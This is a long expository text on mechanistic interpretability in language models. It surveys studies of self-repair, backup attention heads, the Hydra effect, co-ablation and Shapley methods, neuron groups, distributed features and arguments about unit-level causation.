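In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced the behaviour back from the logits by path patching and found a circuit of 26 attention heads. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. Three heads, the name movers, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit, while two negative name movers attend to the same name and lower it. The backup name movers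 don't normally copy the name to the output, but they do when the name movers are removed.

On the prompts used in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 2.57. Ablating all three name movers changed this margin by only 0.28, or 11 per cent. Ablating them together with eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

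Mueller expects preemption to be easier to discover than simultaneous redundancy, because one can find the main cause by ablation, remove it and see what else has become important. Ablation reveals the main cause only if the backup is imperfect. In the preemption circuit built from logic gates, the backup takes over completely, so switching off the main cause leaves the output unchanged. In GPT-2 small, the output drops by 0.28, so ablation can find the main cause. The name movers can also be found by their direct effects, which leave out the backups' response.

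### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (2023), by McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, reports that the language model Chinchilla 7B responds similarly when whole layers are removed. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they recorded every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the later layers' direct effects again.

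In the examples in "The Hydra Effect", ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. The paper named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster whose severed heads grew back. Some feed-forward layers (the layers made of ordinary units) that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less after the ablation. Around the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, where the response tracked the loss most closely, nearly all of that response came from the feed-forward layers.

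Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups develop because of dropout, a training method that switches off parts of the network at random. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to distinguish the two responses. Its output is y = x + f, where x is one component's contribution and f is a later component's response to it. Suppose x is normally 3.

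| Later component | Normal output | Output with x set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure: f = −x | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Self-repair: f = 0 if x is 3, otherwise 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

In both cases, ablating x has no total effect, although the direct effect of x is 3. Under erasure, x made no net contribution to the output, while under self-repair, x produced the whole output and the backup did nothing until the ablation. A researcher cannot distinguish erasure from self-repair using only a large direct effect and a small total effect.

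### Repair of single heads on ordinary text

The earlier experiments used narrow tasks. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) instead ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training data. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

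Many heads in later layers showed repair, in models of several families and sizes. The repair was seldom complete and varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss of the head, so the model did better without it.

Some of this repair came from rescaling rather than from any component. Before computing the logits, a language model divides its running total by a number proportional to the total's size. Removing a head whose output points in the same direction as the total shrinks the total, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. Suppose the logit is 10, the head directly contributes 0.5, and removing the head makes the divisor smaller by a factor of 1.02. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30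 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as only a rough guide.

Rushing and Nanda also looked at individual neurons in the last feed-forward layer. The neurons that compensated most usually lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards, which they call anti-erasure. For example, if a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions and the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. The neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt. When one head in Pythia-160M was ablated, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

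Rushing and Nanda are less worried than Mueller about how self-repair affects the search for circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when repair hides much of their effect. The search is more likely to miss components near the threshold for inclusion, or those used in narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete.

### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues argue that what looks like repair is usually the release of an opposing influence that was there all along. They study the same true-or-false task in which one Llama neuron carried about half the margin. In each of four models, they changed the one or two neurons that matter most, the core, using their dose scale, which runs from 1 (unchanged) through 0 (the midpoint) to −1 (the value from the other statement). At each dose λ, they measured a later component's contribution to the right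 verdict by replacing its activation with the one it had on the other statement. The contributions roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ,

where own is the component's contribution at a dose of 0, and γ is the slope. They call a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B has an own value of −0.33 on true statements and a slope of −0.73. In the intact model, the fitted line puts its contribution at −1.06, so it works against the right verdict. Its contribution is −0.33 when the core's signal is at the midpoint and +0.40 when the signal is reversed. Removing the core's signal therefore raises the neuron's contribution by 0.73. This rise could be mistaken for repair, but the neuron still works against the right verdict, only less strongly.

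Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components, including neurons and parts of attention heads, and found reliable slopes for 68, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They had chosen components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may be different elsewhere. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the responses they checked. That is much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, but the two studies used different interventions and tasks.

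They interpret the straight line as evidence against a backup that switches on at some level of damage. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, but curves predicted them better, so the response was smooth but not strictly linear. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levelled off.

A negative slope also doesn't show that a component opposed the answer in the intact network (a dose of 1). A backup that contributes 0 in the intact network, 0.1 at the midpoint and 0.2 under reversal has a slope of −0.1, so it counts as a counterweight by their definition even though it never opposed the answer. Showing that an opposing influence was released therefore requires a negative contribution at a dose of 1, which the Gemma neuron has.

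The difference matters most for the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues changed two of the model's name movers and examined the ten heads in later layers that the change could reach. Seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. One of them, a negative name mover already known to suppress the model's current prediction, had a slope of −0.89. Five others were backup heads, with slopes from −0.02 to −0.13, so most of the response came from a head that nobody had called a backup.

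Gong and colleagues treat the backups as dormant until the name movers are removed. They score each head by how much the size of its ablation effect grows after the removal, regardless of whether the head helps or hurts. This score would tend to separate the two readings, because an opposing head whose effect shrinks towards zero would score low. The backup heads mostly scored high, which suggests that many of them do more after the removal. But the score could also rise if a head went from weak opposition to strong support.

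Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured both kinds of response on the same task. When they removed ten GPT-2 XL heads that retrieve the right name, the repair totalled 0.97 logits: 0.32 from weaker suppression by heads known to oppose the answer, 0.51 from changes in all other components, and about 0.14 from rescaling. Weaker suppression therefore explained about a third of the repair, and possibly more, because the "other components" include feed-forward layers, which might also have been opposing the answer.

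The amount of repair also depended on the model. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model made up for slightly more than the entire loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model made up for only about 0.12 logits. The smaller model had much more suppression to release, 1.1 logits compared with 0.2, and its other heads also responded more. They checked the trend in a second model family, OPT, but only for this task. A high rate of repair in a small model is therefore weak evidence about repair in a large one.

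Components often oppose each other even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added, in five of the seven model families they examined. This supports the idea that ablation often removes opposition that was already there, although the finding is about whole layers. GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern, so the pattern doesn't explain the backup heads found in GPT-2.

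Both responses probably occur, often in the same network, but a small ablation effect means something different in each case. If a neuron cancels 0.7 of a head's contribution of 1, the small effect of ablating the head accurately measures the head's net effect in the intact network, but if a dormant backup takes over, the small effect understates what the head did. The common objection that self-repair makes ablation unreliable therefore applies mainly to backups.

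### Removing units together

Removing several units at once can reveal redundancy, but the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test. Twenty units have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, which a computer can test in a small network. A thousand units have 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. Testing only pairs of those 1,000 units takes 499,500 tests, which is feasible, but it misses an effect that any one of three units can produce.

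If researchers already know part of a circuit, they can look for its backups more cheaply. Conditional co-ablation, the method of Gong and colleagues, has four steps:

1. Choose a set of components already known to matter, such as the three name movers.
2. Ablate one candidate in the intact network and measure how far the output moves.
3. Ablate the known set, then the candidate as well, and measure how much further the output moves.
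4. Subtract the first measurement from the second, and repeat for every candidate.

A component that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, and a dormant backup scores above zero. The method takes 284 evaluations for the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, with two for each head and two shared across all heads.

Gong and colleagues checked the ranking against the eight backup heads documented earlier. A backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.94, compared with 0.60 for ordinary single ablation and 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact network. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the probability fell to about 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were removed and not on damage in general. The top of the ranking still contained false alarms. Average precision, which is 1 when every backup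 ranks above all other heads, was 0.56.

Removing the name movers while holding the top-ranked heads at their original outputs made the margin fall sharply. This confirms that those heads' response to the removal had sustained the answer. It doesn't settle whether they had been dormant or opposing the answer beforehand, since holding them fixed would prevent either response. The method's main limitation is that someone has to supply the first set, so it can't find two causes that hide each other completely if neither is already known.

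Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise when there is no known set of units to test together. The search tests every unit separately, removes the unit with the largest effect, retests the rest in the damaged network, and repeats until removing more units changes little. Choosing ten units out of 1,000 this way takes 1,000 + 999 + … + 991 = 9,955 tests. In the saturating example, the first removal lowers B by only 0.018 and the second by 0.964, so the search finds both units if it continues after the first removal.

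A search that removes one unit at a time may never find the two inputs to a perfect OR gate. Removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so the search can't distinguish them from the hundreds of units that do nothing. Denoising, which restores one unit at a time, would reveal either input immediately, but it may never find the inputs to an AND gate, because restoring only one of them doesn't change the output.

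### Activating a silent unit

Mueller also recommends giving a unit a high activation on inputs where it is normally inactive. A search would then keep a unit if ablating it weakens the behaviour or activating it produces the behaviour. In the saturating example, activating either A₁ or A₂ while the other is off raises B from 0.018 to 0.982.

Switching on a unit by itself shows what it can do, which is not always what it did. In the preemption circuit, switching on the backup alone turns on the output, although the backup did not contribute when the main cause was active. A unit on a dormant pathway would also pass this test, so the test has to use an activation that the unit reaches on real inputs. Even then, passing should count only as a reason to look for cases where the unit does have this effect.

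### Shapley values and interactions

Another method credits each unit with what it adds to different combinations of units. Let v(S) be the output when the units in the set S work normally and all the others are ablated. A unit's Shapley value is the average amount that restoring it adds to v, over all possible orders of restoring the units one by one.

When two units feed an OR gate, the unit added first raises the output by 1 and the other adds 0. Each unit is first in one of the two possible orders, so its average contribution, the Shapley value, is ½. For an AND gate, the first unit adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each Shapley value is again ½. The Shapley value alone therefore can't show whether either unit would have been enough or both were needed.

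The interaction term v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none) distinguishes them by comparing the two units' joint effect with the sum of their separate effects. The table also includes a third case, in which each unit contributes half the output regardless of the other unit.

| Combination | v(none) | v(1) | v(2) | v(12) | Each Shapley value | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | −1 |
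| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | +1 |
| Sum | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |

The saturating units are nearly an OR gate. Each has a Shapley value of 0.49, and their interaction is −0.95. Gong and colleagues use a similar term, but theirs measures damage instead of output, so redundancy is positive. They also prove that removing a known set of components changes a candidate's effect by the sum of all its interactions with that set, including those among three or more components. With the three name movers as the known set, each candidate has seven such interactions, and conditional co-ablation gives their total without computing them separately.

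Averaging gives a redundant unit a nonzero value where single ablation gives zero, but that value shrinks as the number of redundant units grows. Ten units feeding one OR gate have a Shapley value of 0.1 each, and 1,000 have 0.001 each, so a fixed threshold can still exclude them all. The average also doesn't show which cause acted on a particular occasion. The preemption circuit has the same truth table as OR, so its two inputs each have a value of ½, with an interaction of −1, although only one of them caused the output. Identifying that input requires examining the units between the inputs and the output.

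Computing Shapley values exactly requires v for every subset, which is again about a million runs for 20 units and an impossible number for 1,000. One can instead estimate them from randomly chosen orders. With 1,000 units, each order takes about 1,000 runs, so 1,000 orders take about a million. Neuron Shapley applies these values to the parts of trained networks, and Fakhar and Hilgetag used them in a lesion study of a small game-playing network. On average, half of the steps in these calculations add a unit to a network in which most of the other units are still ablated. A unit's value therefore depends heavily on how the network behaves when badly damaged, and on whether the experimenter sets ablated units to zero or to their averages.

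## Tests of neuron groups in language models

Because testing neurons one at a time can miss redundant ones, researchers have begun to remove or keep whole sets of neurons. But removing enough neurons will damage almost any behaviour, so experimenters have to check that the damage is specific to the behaviour they are studying.

### Measuring necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A set of neurons is necessary for a behaviour if removing the set disrupts the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when the experimenter keeps the set and removes other neurons. The set is specific to the behaviour if removing it impairs that behaviour more than others.

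Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, measure necessity and sufficiency by how much an intervention changes the model's next-token probabilities. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all tokens, where p is a token's original probability and q is its probability after the intervention. The divergence is zero if nothing changes. If there are two possible tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, changing both probabilities to 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.37, and swapping them gives 1.76.

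A set counts as necessary on a prompt if removing it gives a divergence of at least 0.7, and as sufficient if keeping only that set in the chosen layers gives a divergence of at most 0.2. Removing all the neurons in those layers must also give at least 0.7. Without this check, any set would look sufficient in a layer that made no difference to the output.

Other researchers use "sufficient" for a different test. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, run a model on "The key to the cabinet" but replace the activations of a set of neurons with those from "The keys to the cabinet". The set is sufficient to the extent that the model's preference moves from "is" to "are". The two tests can give different results when neurons are redundant. Any one of these neurons may pass the keep-only test even though patching it alone changes nothing.

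For specificity, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare the accuracy a task loses when they remove its own circuit with the average it loses when they remove other tasks' circuits. They call the difference the specificity gap. Suppose there are two tasks, and removing each one's set has these effects:

| Set removed | Points lost on task A | Points lost on task B |
|---|---|---|
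| A's set | 60 | 50 |
| B's set | 10 | 60 |

Removing A's set also lowers performance on task B by 50 points, even though the gap for A, 60 − 10 = 50 points, makes the set look highly specific. The gap for a single task therefore doesn't show whether removing its set affects the other tasks. The average gap over all tasks, here 30 points, does show this because it compares every own-task loss with every cross-task loss.

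### Small groups that pass

When Llama-3.1-8B reads "Diagnostic services play an", its top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 0.75. If Shilov and colleagues remove six neurons, one in each of six layers, the top prediction becomes "crucial", which can't follow "an". They tested the six on 8,000 prompts that ended in the article "an":

| Intervention in the six layers | Median divergence |
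|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Remove all the neurons except four "always on" ones | 3.15 |
| Keep only the six and the "always on" neurons | 0.053 |

The "always on" neurons are those that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts. Removing the six "always on" neurons did more damage than removing almost all of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, while removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. Perhaps some of the other neurons make words such as "crucial" more likely, and the six normally outweigh them.

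A search that removed these neurons one at a time would have missed all six. On 100 prompts where the group passed the tests, Shilov and colleagues kept each of the 64 possible subsets of the six in turn and removed every other neuron in those layers except the "always on" ones. The average divergence was 0.06 with the full group and 4.56 with none of the six. Removing any single member left it between 0.06 and 0.07. Keeping only one particular neuron in layer 14 lowered the divergence to 0.68, but removing that neuron from the full group had little effect because the others could replace it. Even two of the others together lowered the divergence to about 0.2.

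Other groups depend on a single neuron. One group helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text. Removing one of its neurons, in layer 23, raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Single-unit tests would probably have found that neuron.

Shilov and colleagues found these behaviours by running the model on ten million prompts, without choosing any in advance. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient, the rate at which the log-probability of the top token changes with that activation. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, linked pairs that appeared together unusually often, and split the resulting network into groups of up to 128 neurons. On 10.3 per cent of new prompts, at least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer. For explanations that covered at least 12 layers, the figure was 3.3 per cent.

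How strongly a neuron fires is a poor guide to its effect on the next token, so choosing neurons by activation alone worked badly. In a smaller comparison, groups built with the activation-times-gradient score covered 9.94 per cent of prompts. Groups built with three scores that ignored the gradient covered between 2.5 and 2.8 per cent, slightly less than the 2.91 per cent for groups with randomly exchanged members.

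Arithmetic seems to need larger groups. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama-3 models the same sums as symbols, Python code and word problems. For each format they ranked neurons by activation patching, then took the neurons that ranked highly in all three. They tested this shared set in two ways:

- In knockout runs, they replaced the shared neurons' activations with averages and left everything else alone.
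- In keep-only runs, they did the reverse from layer 16 onward, replacing every feed-forward neuron outside the shared set. They left attention and the earlier layers intact.

In Llama-3-8B, knocking out the shared set quickly degraded performance, while knocking out a random set of the same size had little effect. In keep-only runs for addition and subtraction, performance approached that of the full model with roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer, or about 1,600 to 8,000 across the 16 later layers. This is far more than the six neurons for "an". Multiplication and division improved more gradually.

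However, the performance measure is lenient, because a model can score highly and still give wrong answers. The measure is based on the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit. If the right answer has a logit of 18 and a wrong one has 20, this ratio is 0.9, even though the model gets the sum wrong.

Naganna and colleagues also tried to repair mistakes on arithmetic problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. They patched the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this fixed more than 97 per cent of the failures with symbols, while patching random neurons fixed almost none. They conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. But the patches covered layers 16 onward, and from layer 19 on a simple classifier could already read the answer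 more than half the time. The patched neurons may only have delivered an answer that the successful run had already computed, as the neuron in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example did.

In the final version of Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues identified 18 neurons and one attention head that carry most of the information about whether a subject is singular or plural. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and eight at the position where the model predicts the verb. The log-probability of the correct verb form normally exceeds that of the wrong one by 3.48. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages reduced this margin by 78 per cent, to 0.76. Replacing them with activations from a paired sentence, whose subject was singular instead of plural or the reverse, moved the margin to −2.29. Changing the subject itself moves it to −3.48, so the replacement produced 83 per cent of that change.

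The circuit also worked on 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia, where the two figures were 73 and 82 per cent. It failed when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Yao and colleagues picked some of the neurons by hand and don't claim to have found the whole mechanism. They left out the first layer, for example, because removing its neurons at the subject destroys the model's performance.

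### Groups that change or that the task can spare

Li and Subramani looked for circuits in a more uniform way, across six tasks and five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, picking the right name in a sentence, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10 per cent of neurons by estimated effect. They defined a task's circuit as the neurons that were in this top 10 per cent for at least half the examples. They then repeated the process with whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks instead of neurons.

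The table gives results for one of the two methods of estimating effects. Reuse is the share of an example's list that belongs to the task's circuit.

| Parts of the circuit | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and feed-forward blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Large components thus recur across examples but don't distinguish between tasks, whereas neurons do, although most neurons that matter for one example don't matter for most of the others. Both methods showed this difference, but they often identified different neurons for the same task.

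The size of the components explains part of this contrast. Gemma 2 2B has 234 attention heads and feed-forward blocks, so the top tenth contains 24. On average, between 20 and 24 of these were feed-forward blocks, and the model has only 26 such blocks. Any two tasks will therefore share most of their top components, and removing those components removes most of the model's feed-forward layers. The low reuse of neurons is harder to dismiss, because neurons were reused much less than large components at every list length tested.

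A circuit built from recurring parts can miss the parts that matter in individual examples. In the name task, removing the neurons that recurred across examples left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani repeated the test in Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders, and every answer stayed correct when they removed the 256 shared features. But removing each sentence's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between sentences.

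Information can also be readable from a few activations and remain available after they are removed. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, trained simple classifiers to tell AI-written from human text using BERT's internal activations. For each of six AI generators, the classifier could use 9,216 activations, and a separate procedure selected 53 to 92 of them as especially useful. Replacing the selected activations with their averages lowered accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points for five generators. For the sixth, Cohere, accuracy fell by 1.06 points, compared with 0.06 when randomly chosen activations were replaced.

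Patching gave a more positive result. When Blicharz and Grunwald put the selected values from an AI-written text into the record of a human-written one, the classifier's verdict changed 10 to 16 times as often as with random numbers, but still for only 1.07 to 8.15 per cent of texts. They call the selected numbers sufficient to drive the classifier's verdicts, but with so few changes, the numbers are sufficient only in a weak sense. Stronger evidence comes from classifiers trained on fewer than 70 of these numbers alone, which reached 86.5 to 97.2 per cent accuracy. The selected numbers therefore contain information that distinguishes AI-written from human-written text, although other numbers contain it too.

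The selection procedure helps to explain this. It penalises the use of many numbers, so it tends to keep one of several that carry similar information and drop the rest. The classifier that Blicharz and Grunwald tested could read all the numbers, including the dropped ones, and spread its reliance widely. These numbers are also coordinates of a running total to which many units contribute, not activations of single units in the sense used so far. Blicharz and Grunwald changed only the record that the classifier read and did not rerun BERT. Their result concerns where a classifier can find information and reveals little about how BERT uses it.

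Even when a behaviour is well localised, the components that produce it may change during training. Yao and colleagues followed subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B and ten runs of the smaller Pythia-410M. All the models learned it within the first 2 per cent of training. At that point in Pythia-1B, two attention heads in layer 15 carried nearly all the information about grammatical number. By step 18,000 of 143,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and over the rest of training many of the neurons that had worked with a layer-15 head came to work with the layer-13 head. None of the 11 models had the same three leading heads at the end of training as at step 2,000.

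The neurons were more stable. In Pythia-1B, about 42 neurons at the subject were needed for at least half the effect at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Eighteen of the 21 neurons from step 18,000 were still in the set at the end of training. Most of the smaller models also came to rely on fewer neurons, except for two in which training had briefly gone wrong. Agreement behaviour looked much the same throughout, so behaviour alone does not reveal which components produce it, and a circuit found in one version of a model may not be the one used in another.

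### Why the results differ

The behaviours have little in common. Choosing a word after "an" is a frequent task with a simple rule. Detecting AI-written text probably draws on many weak clues, and nobody had trained this BERT to do it. Shilov and colleagues suggest that training may concentrate frequent computations with exact answers in a few neurons to reduce interference from other tasks. They haven't tested this, and their method also finds frequent behaviours more easily. The type of task can't be the whole explanation, since Yao and colleagues found both a diffuse and a sparse mechanism for the same grammatical rule.

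The tests of sufficiency also leave different amounts of the model intact. In the "an" test, the experimenters removed feed-forward neurons in only six of 32 layers, at the last position in the text. Attention in every layer and all neurons in the other 26 layers still worked. The six neurons can replace the feed-forward computation in their own layers, but they could not select a word without the rest of the model. The arithmetic test similarly left attention and the first 16 layers intact, and these could process the problem and carry its numbers to the final position. A circuit that had to work without these parts would be larger.

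The studies also differ in how they remove neurons and in what they compare the results with:

| Study | Replacement values | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | Zero | Random neurons, and groups with exchanged members |
| Naganna and colleagues | Average | Random sets of the same size |
| Li and Subramani | Zero, then repeated with averages | Random sets, and other tasks' circuits |
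| Blicharz and Grunwald | Average, or values from another text | Random sets of the same size |
| Yao and colleagues | Average, or values from the paired sentence | All the neurons in the layers concerned |

The replacement value probably matters less here than it can for a single neuron. When Li and Subramani used averages instead of zeros, the average specificity gap rose from 29.4 to 36.1 points for neurons and stayed near zero for large components, so the gap was still much larger for neurons.

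Six random neurons are a weak comparison, because most of the 86,016 neurons in the six "an" layers do little on any given prompt. Groups formed by exchanging members are a stricter one, because their neurons often influence predictions. These groups still passed on nearly 3 per cent of prompts, which suggests that some of the 10.3 per cent comes from having influential neurons rather than from their particular combination.

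Comparing a group with random sets cannot show that the group is specific to its task. Removing a circuit of heads and blocks usually did more damage than removing a random set of the same size, but removing a circuit from an unrelated task did about as much damage as removing the task's own circuit. The arithmetic study compared its shared neurons only with random ones, and only on arithmetic problems. It cites earlier work in which removing arithmetic neurons left many other abilities comparatively unaffected, but it did not test this itself. The evidence for the six "an" neurons is indirect. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed the tests, 99.7 per cent ended in "an". That count excludes any prompt where removing the group did damage but keeping it was not enough.

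Even the neuron circuits that Li and Subramani call specific are only relatively specific. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own neurons reduced accuracy to zero on addition and by 55 to 72 per cent on the colour and science questions. Removing another task's neurons still reduced accuracy on these tasks by 26 to 31 per cent.

### Features that lie along a direction

A group may affect several tasks because its neurons store information jointly. In a distributed representation, a feature corresponds to a pattern of activation across many neurons, each of which also takes part in other patterns. The feature is then a weighted combination of neurons, called a direction, rather than a single neuron.

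Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Suppose they record whether a noun is plural and whether it refers to a person:

| Noun | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctors | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| keys | 3 | 5 | 8 | −2 |
| doctor | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| key | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |

A later unit can distinguish plural from singular using the sum of the two neurons' activations, and people from things using the difference. One neuron alone is not enough for either distinction, since an activation of 3 in neuron 1, for example, could come from "keys" or "doctor".

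Each neuron's average activation is 3. Setting neuron 1 to 3 changes nothing for "keys" or "doctor". For "doctors" and "key", it makes the sum 6 and the difference 0, which erases both facts. Setting both neurons to 3 erases both facts for every noun, so the pair is needed to record number but doesn't record only number. Lowering both neurons by 2 turns the pattern for "doctors" into the one for "doctor", and "keys" into "key". This moves the activations along the direction for number and leaves the other fact unchanged.

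Here there are as many features as neurons. Superposition is the idea that networks store more features than they have neurons, so that the directions must overlap. Suppose feature A sets the two neurons to (1, 0), feature B sets them to (0, 1), and feature C sets them to (1, 1). With h₁ and h₂ as the two activations, three later ReLU units can read the features:

- A = max(0, h₁ − h₂)
- B = max(0, h₂ − h₁)
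- C = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1)

This works as long as only one feature is present. If A and B occur together, they give (1, 1), which the later units treat as C, so the arrangement is useful only if features rarely occur together. It also makes ablation misleading. Zeroing the first neuron when C is present leaves (0, 1), so the later units respond as if B were present.

Li and Subramani mention superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied in small models in 2022, as one reason why different tasks share components. Another is that the shared components do general work that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 feed-forward blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads attended mostly to the start of the text in every task. Overlap between circuits can't distinguish the two explanations. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to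 change one feature's direction inside a shared component and check whether the other tasks were unaffected.

Evidence suggests that a single neuron causes a behaviour if changing it alone alters that behaviour on varied inputs, spares other behaviours, and has nearly the same effect as changing it along with other neurons. The neuron in the copying group meets part of this standard, since removing it disrupts the prediction even when the rest of its group remains. If a group is the cause, its members should have small effects separately and a large effect together, and the same members should recur on new examples. The "an" neurons fit this description well.

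A direction is the better candidate if changing it has nearly the full effect and changing everything at right angles to it has almost none. Yao and colleagues found such a direction in the output of the layer-13 attention head of Pythia-1B, which they treated as a list of 256 numbers. Replacing the whole output with its average removed 67 per cent of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing only the part along that direction removed 71 per cent, while replacing the part along the other 255 directions slightly increased the preference. They found the direction with a search trained on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on other pairs, which makes overfitting less likely. These results come from an attention head, so they are not evidence about how any layer of neurons stores grammatical number.

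A direction may consist almost entirely of one neuron. If its weights are 0.99 on one neuron and 0.14 on another, patching the first neuron alone should work nearly as well as patching the whole direction. If it does, the single neuron is the better description because it is simpler. A mechanism can also involve both groups and directions. In Pythia-1B, ten neurons process the subject's number, and an attention head then carries it along a single direction. Shilov and colleagues similarly suggest that some of their groups may consist of neurons in different layers that reinforce one or two shared directions.

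Replacing neurons with directions from a sparse autoencoder doesn't necessarily make a circuit stable across examples. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of these features were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits and about equally specific, but reuse across examples rose only from 9.4 to 17.3 per cent. Most of that increase came from the addition task.

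## Arguments over whether the unit or the network is the cause

Several of the experiments on redundancy and on neuron groups suggest a general argument that the network as a whole, rather than any single unit, produces the behaviour. A unit affects the output only through other units, so its effect depends on their weights and activations. The same activation might have no effect in another network, or the opposite effect in the same network on another input.

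### Background conditions

The premises are true. In the rewired XOR network, even the direction of h₁'s effect depended on whether h₂ could respond. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because every cause needs background conditions. A match lights only if it is dry and there is oxygen, yet striking it is still a cause of the flame. The argument would also rule out groups of units, layers and directions as causes, since they depend on the rest of the network too. It would even rule out the whole network, which does nothing without an input and a working computer.

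Naming the network as the cause also fails to answer many of the questions people ask, because what counts as background depends on what is being compared. Suppose a language model continues "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". Its weights are the same both times, so they can't by themselves explain why the outputs differ, but a difference in activations might. The weights would matter if the question were why this model gets agreement right and an untrained one doesn't.

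Another version of the argument holds that a layer's full pattern of activations guarantees the output, so no single unit contributes anything more. Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* discusses the exclusion principle behind this reasoning, under which X is irrelevant to an outcome if factors distinct from X guarantee it. The principle correctly rules out the commands of a boy in a Ray Bradbury novel who thinks he makes the courthouse clock boom, since its cogwheel and clapper are enough. But it works badly when X is part of what guarantees the outcome. If a pigeon pecks at patches that are red and round, a patch's being both is enough to make it peck, but nobody would call the redness irrelevant. A unit's activity is likewise part of its layer's pattern, so it can be relevant even though the pattern guarantees the output.

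### Stability and specificity

The objection does show that some causes depend on their background more than others. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, argues that true causal claims can differ in how useful they are for explanation. One of his criteria is stability, the extent to which a causal relationship holds when background conditions change.

For a logic gate, one can measure stability by counting the settings of the other inputs for which switching one input changes the output.

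| Gate | Share of settings where one input matters |
|---|---|
| Copy of one input | All |
| XOR of 2 inputs | All, but half the time in the opposite direction |
| AND or OR of 2 inputs | 1/2 |
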